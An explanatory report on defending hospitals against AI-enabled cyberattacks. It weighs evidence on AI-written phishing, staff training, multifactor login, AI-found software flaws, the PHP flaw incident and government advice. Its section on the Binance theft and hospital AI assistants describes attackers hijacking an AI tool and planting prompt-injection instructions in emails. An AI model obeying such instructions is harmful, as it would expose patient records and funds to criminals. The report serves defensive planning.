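Bethany and colleagues ran the larger of two experiments that measured real clicks. They sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 university employees, including student workers. Communications professionals wrote half the emails and a language model wrote the other half, from the same instructions. All of the emails seemed to come from inside the university, as they would if an attacker had taken over a colleague's account.

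| Subject of the email | Clicked, human-written | Clicked, AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Topical event at the university | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Job offer from an unfamiliar colleague | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

About 5 percent of recipients entered data on the fake page. The AI emails got significantly more clicks only on the topical subject, and since each figure comes from a single email, the difference may reflect the two particular emails more than AI authorship. The apparent sender mattered much more than whether AI wrote the email. Emails that appeared to come from a supervisor got more than four times as many clicks as the job offer. Even among the 201 staff in IT and information security, 27 clicked.

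Heiding and colleagues used only 101 volunteers but automated the whole attack. Their AI program searched the web for information on each person, wrote a personal email and recorded whether the person clicked. Of the people who got ordinary phishing emails, 12 percent clicked, compared with 54 percent of those who got emails written by either human experts or the AI. With help from a person, the AI reached 56 percent. The rates would probably be lower in a workplace, because the volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and would have found an unexpected message with a link less odd than a hospital clerk would.

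The experts and the AI did equally well, but the experts wrote one email for their whole group of about 25 people, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. Having human experts write individual emails to 10,000 targets would be too expensive. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences.

More recent studies measure opinions instead of clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from a public collection, and the more personal an email was, the less they suspected it. But *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) notes that a message fails if it contains a detail the recipient knows to be wrong or unusual.

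The click experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and today's models are probably more persuasive. Even in 2024, a clerk had little chance of telling a good AI phishing email from a good human one, so advice to look for spelling mistakes is out of date.

### What phishing training achieves

Many organizations send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this approach with 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, using eight monthly emails in 2023. The researchers randomly divided the employees into five groups. When employees clicked, four groups saw different kinds of training page, and the control group saw only an error message.

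Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, whose average across the ten phishing emails was about 14 percent. The choice of email made far more difference than training. A message about vacation policy drew clicks from 31 percent of employees, compared with fewer than 2 percent for one about an Outlook password. An organization that uses different emails before and after training could therefore mistake the effect of the email for the effect of the training.

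The yearly security course did not help either. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

The training pages had little effect partly because few people read them. More than half of all visits ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than a quarter of the people who saw a page completed it. Those who completed an interactive page were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email. The page may have taught them something, or people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with. Employees who repeatedly completed the non-interactive pages did worse afterwards.

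Over the eight months, 56 percent of the employees clicked at least once, up from about 10 percent in the first month. An attacker who keeps trying will therefore get a click from somebody. If 50 employees each have a 10 percent chance of clicking on an email, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 99.5 percent. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3 percent, the chance of at least one click is still 98.7 percent.

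Earlier trials of phishing training were no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports on a company that showed a training page to half of its participants. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. According to Ho and colleagues, a smaller follow-up by the same team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning staff of the consequences of failing future tests. The follow-up also found that training could make employees overconfident.

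In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied repeat clicking in records of 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, such as jobs or habits that made some of them likely to click. Clicking and then seeing the training page seemed to raise the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

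Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect, but pages that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. Because the differences between people persist, a hospital may benefit more from giving its most exposed staff stronger technical protection than from giving them another course. Recruiters who have to open attachments from strangers all day are an obvious example.

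Reporting is probably the most useful habit to teach. Only about 6 percent of the recipients in Hydari and colleagues' data reported a simulated email. But at that rate, an email sent to 500 people would produce about 28 reports, and the security team may need only one early report to delete it from every inbox. In 90 days, the system at Bethany and colleagues' university removed 40,944 phishing emails that had already been delivered. Reporting works less well when an AI writes a different email to each person.

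### Login protection and its cost

The evidence for a second login step is much stronger. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many of Microsoft's business accounts attackers took over between April and September 2022. The rate was 1.0 percent for accounts with only a password and 0.008 percent for accounts with a second step, a reduction of 99.2 percent. The study was not randomized, and organizations that require a second step are probably more careful in other ways. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the service.

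Their second result covers 7,861 accounts that had a second login step and where an attacker had the password and tried to use it. The second step stopped 98.6 percent of the attempts. It failed 1.7 percent of the time with text messages and about 1 percent of the time with an app. This result doesn't depend on comparing careful organizations with careless ones.

Targeted attacks are harder to stop than bulk phishing. In tests on personal accounts, Google (2019) found that text-message codes stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing but only 76 percent of targeted attacks. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 99 percent of bulk phishing and 90 percent of targeted attacks.

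Suppose attackers send the hospital 10,000 phishing emails. If the filter stops 95 percent, 500 get through, and if 5 percent of those recipients enter their password, the attackers have 25 passwords.

| Protection after the filter | Accounts lost |
|---|---|
| Password only | 25 |
| Password only, with training as effective as at UC San Diego Health | 22 |
| Text-message codes, against targeted attacks | 6 |
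| Phone prompts, against targeted attacks | 2 or 3 |
| Second step as effective as in the Microsoft study | Fewer than 1 |

These figures are probably too optimistic, because they come from different sources and are based on the assumption that the layers fail independently. The large gap between training and a second login step would remain even if the assumptions were considerably wrong.

The second login step can delay legitimate users. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko et al., 2019) found that 52 percent of legitimate users failed to sign in when Google gave them an extra challenge, although 97 percent got into their accounts within a short period. Even a short delay can be too long in an emergency room, so a hospital needs spare security keys on every ward and a way to open urgent records without a key. It should log each use of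 this emergency access and review it afterwards.

On this evidence, login keys are easily worth their cost, and administrators and the people who handle payments should get them first. Call-back checks are probably worthwhile too, since they take a few minutes and one fraudulent transfer can be very expensive. Mail filtering is worth having because it removes most bulk attacks before anyone has to judge whether a message is genuine. The case for limited access, separated networks and offline backups rests more on how they work than on trials, but they are the only layers here that still help once an intruder is inside. Training pages are the worst value for money. A hospital may have to keep them for its insurer or regulator, but it shouldn't rely on them for much protection.

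Phishing incidents are also expensive. Bethany and colleagues' university estimated that its staff spent $4.8 million worth of time on them over two years, and one attack that affected seven accounts cost about $73,500.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

Besides phishing, attackers use flaws in software, which AI has made much easier to find. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the year's count of newly recorded flaws had already passed 100,000, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. At a constant share, though, twice as many flaws means twice as many attacks to prepare for, and the hospital doesn't know in advance which 1.4 percent to fix first.

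Fixing software flaws is much slower than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of the public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those reports were presumably recent, and fixes take time, but reporting a flaw doesn't protect users until the maintainers fix it.

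ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports that in August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, with help from an AI model. In some setups, an attacker could use the flaws to take control of a server without a password. The PHP project planned a coordinated release of the fixes, but details leaked two days early, and it had to rush the fixes out on October 21. Scanning and attempted attacks began within hours.

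Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who couldn't install the fixes to go offline. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website where it published its advice. About three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

Some experts concluded that the threat had been exaggerated. It is hard to tell whether they were right, because the precautions may partly explain why so little happened. The flaws were also difficult to exploit. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), an attacker could take control of a server only by knowing the exact version and build of PHP it ran. Most of the confirmed break-ins involved firewalls whose administration pages were open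 to the internet. Organizations that had closed those pages to outsiders had a second layer of defense before anyone knew about the flaws.

Installing the fix was also not enough. Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, notes that the flaws could expose passwords and other login credentials, which remain valid until someone changes them. One attempted attack dated from October 17, before the details became public. PHP also runs inside phone systems, firewalls and other products whose owners may not know they have it.

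### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. The attackers had prepared for months, held fake job interviews, and taken control of one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked tool was the only new part of the attack, since the hackers could have done everything else without AI.

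An institution that adopts AI to save time or improve its security is therefore giving attackers something new to take over. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber agency, had warned about this in May. It advises organizations to give an AI tool as little access as possible, to make its actions traceable, and to let it act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Cryptocurrency transfers are almost impossible to reverse, so this advice would rule out letting an AI tool make them alone. Whether such limits would have protected Binance depends on what the tool could do and what else the attackers controlled by then.

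A hospital faces an equivalent danger if it uses an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can also open patient records. A gang could use prompt injection, putting instructions in an email to manipulate the assistant, without having to fool a clerk.

### What governments advise

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, known as the Five Eyes, issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that AI will transform hacking within months and that "defense in depth remains essential". It urges leaders to do five things:

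1. Connect fewer systems to the internet, and isolate those that don't need a connection.
2. Install security fixes faster.
3. Deal with systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Tighten control over who can access what.
5. Rehearse for a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had given similar advice in May. Its *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) also recommends collecting and keeping less personal data, because thieves cannot steal records that a hospital has deleted. The Australian guidance covers using AI for defense. For example, a model can search an organization's systems for minor weaknesses that together would let an intruder reach something important. A person might take weeks to notice such a combination.

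The regulators acknowledge that little of this is new. That fits the argument that institutions can harden their systems without a precise forecast, since the same measures made sense before anyone worried about AI agents. It also raises the question of why so many organizations have still not taken them when they evidently had the advice.

The evidence supports stronger advice in places. The ICO tells organizations to require a second login step for email, remote access and administrators, but doesn't distinguish text-message codes from keys that resist phishing. It also recommends regular staff training on AI-written phishing. Given the results at UC San Diego Health, an organization that can afford either the keys or the training, but not both, should buy the keys.

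### Who pays

A hospital pays for its own security, but patients, insurers and neighboring hospitals share the cost of an attack, so the hospital will tend to spend less than would be best for everyone. Governments can correct this with grants or legal requirements. In the United States, it is unclear whether the federal government or the states would do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a proposal by the administration to move core responsibilities for protecting infrastructure to the states. State officials may know their local utilities better, but a small state is unlikely to have many people who can investigate a foreign intelligence service.

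Some of the most important institutions are so small that they are overlooked. Tom's Hardware reports that the PHP project has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, who had known about the underlying problem for two years without realizing how serious it was. Much of the economy depends on their work, but no hospital or bank has much reason to fund it alone. Spending a few million dollars on such projects might protect more institutions than spending the same amount on a single institution.

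Old systems are also expensive to update. About 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported, and the owner of an old website may have to rewrite it before it will work with a newer version. A hospital's scanner can outlast the software that controls it, and replacing a working scanner to get a security update is hard to justify. It is cheaper to keep the scanner on its own network and let it communicate with as few other machines as possible.

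Small institutions can often buy protection from a larger company. OVHcloud's *php2shell* (2026) describes how the hosting provider patched PHP for more than six million customer websites. Its engineers wrote patches for eight old versions that had no official fix, and customers didn't have to do anything. A village clinic could not have done this itself. But many customers share each server and all of them depend on the same engineers, so one mistake at the provider could affect millions of sites at once.

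### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

Recorded losses don't yet settle how much AI contributes to fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that victims linked about $893 million of their 2025 losses to AI, roughly a twentieth of the total. For business email compromise, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI-related losses at just over $30 million, about 1 percent of all losses from that type of fraud. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. A clerk fooled by a well-written email usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. The figures also predate the models of 2026.

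Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own software for flaws before anyone else sees it, and the researchers who found the PHP flaws told the project in August, more than two months before the details leaked. Defenders can also choose layers that don't depend on outwitting the attacker. A security key protects against a convincing phishing email as well as it does against a clumsy one, and a hacker can't reach an offline backup without physical access to it.

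Attackers have the advantage of speed. Once a model has found a flaw, it may need only hours to write an attack, while a hospital has to learn of the fix, test it on equipment that patients depend on, and find a time to install it. AI can shorten some of these steps, but it can't free up intensive care equipment that patients are using. For the next few years, AI will probably help attackers most against institutions with old systems and few technical staff. Defenders will probably benefit most where a large provider can patch millions of machines at once.
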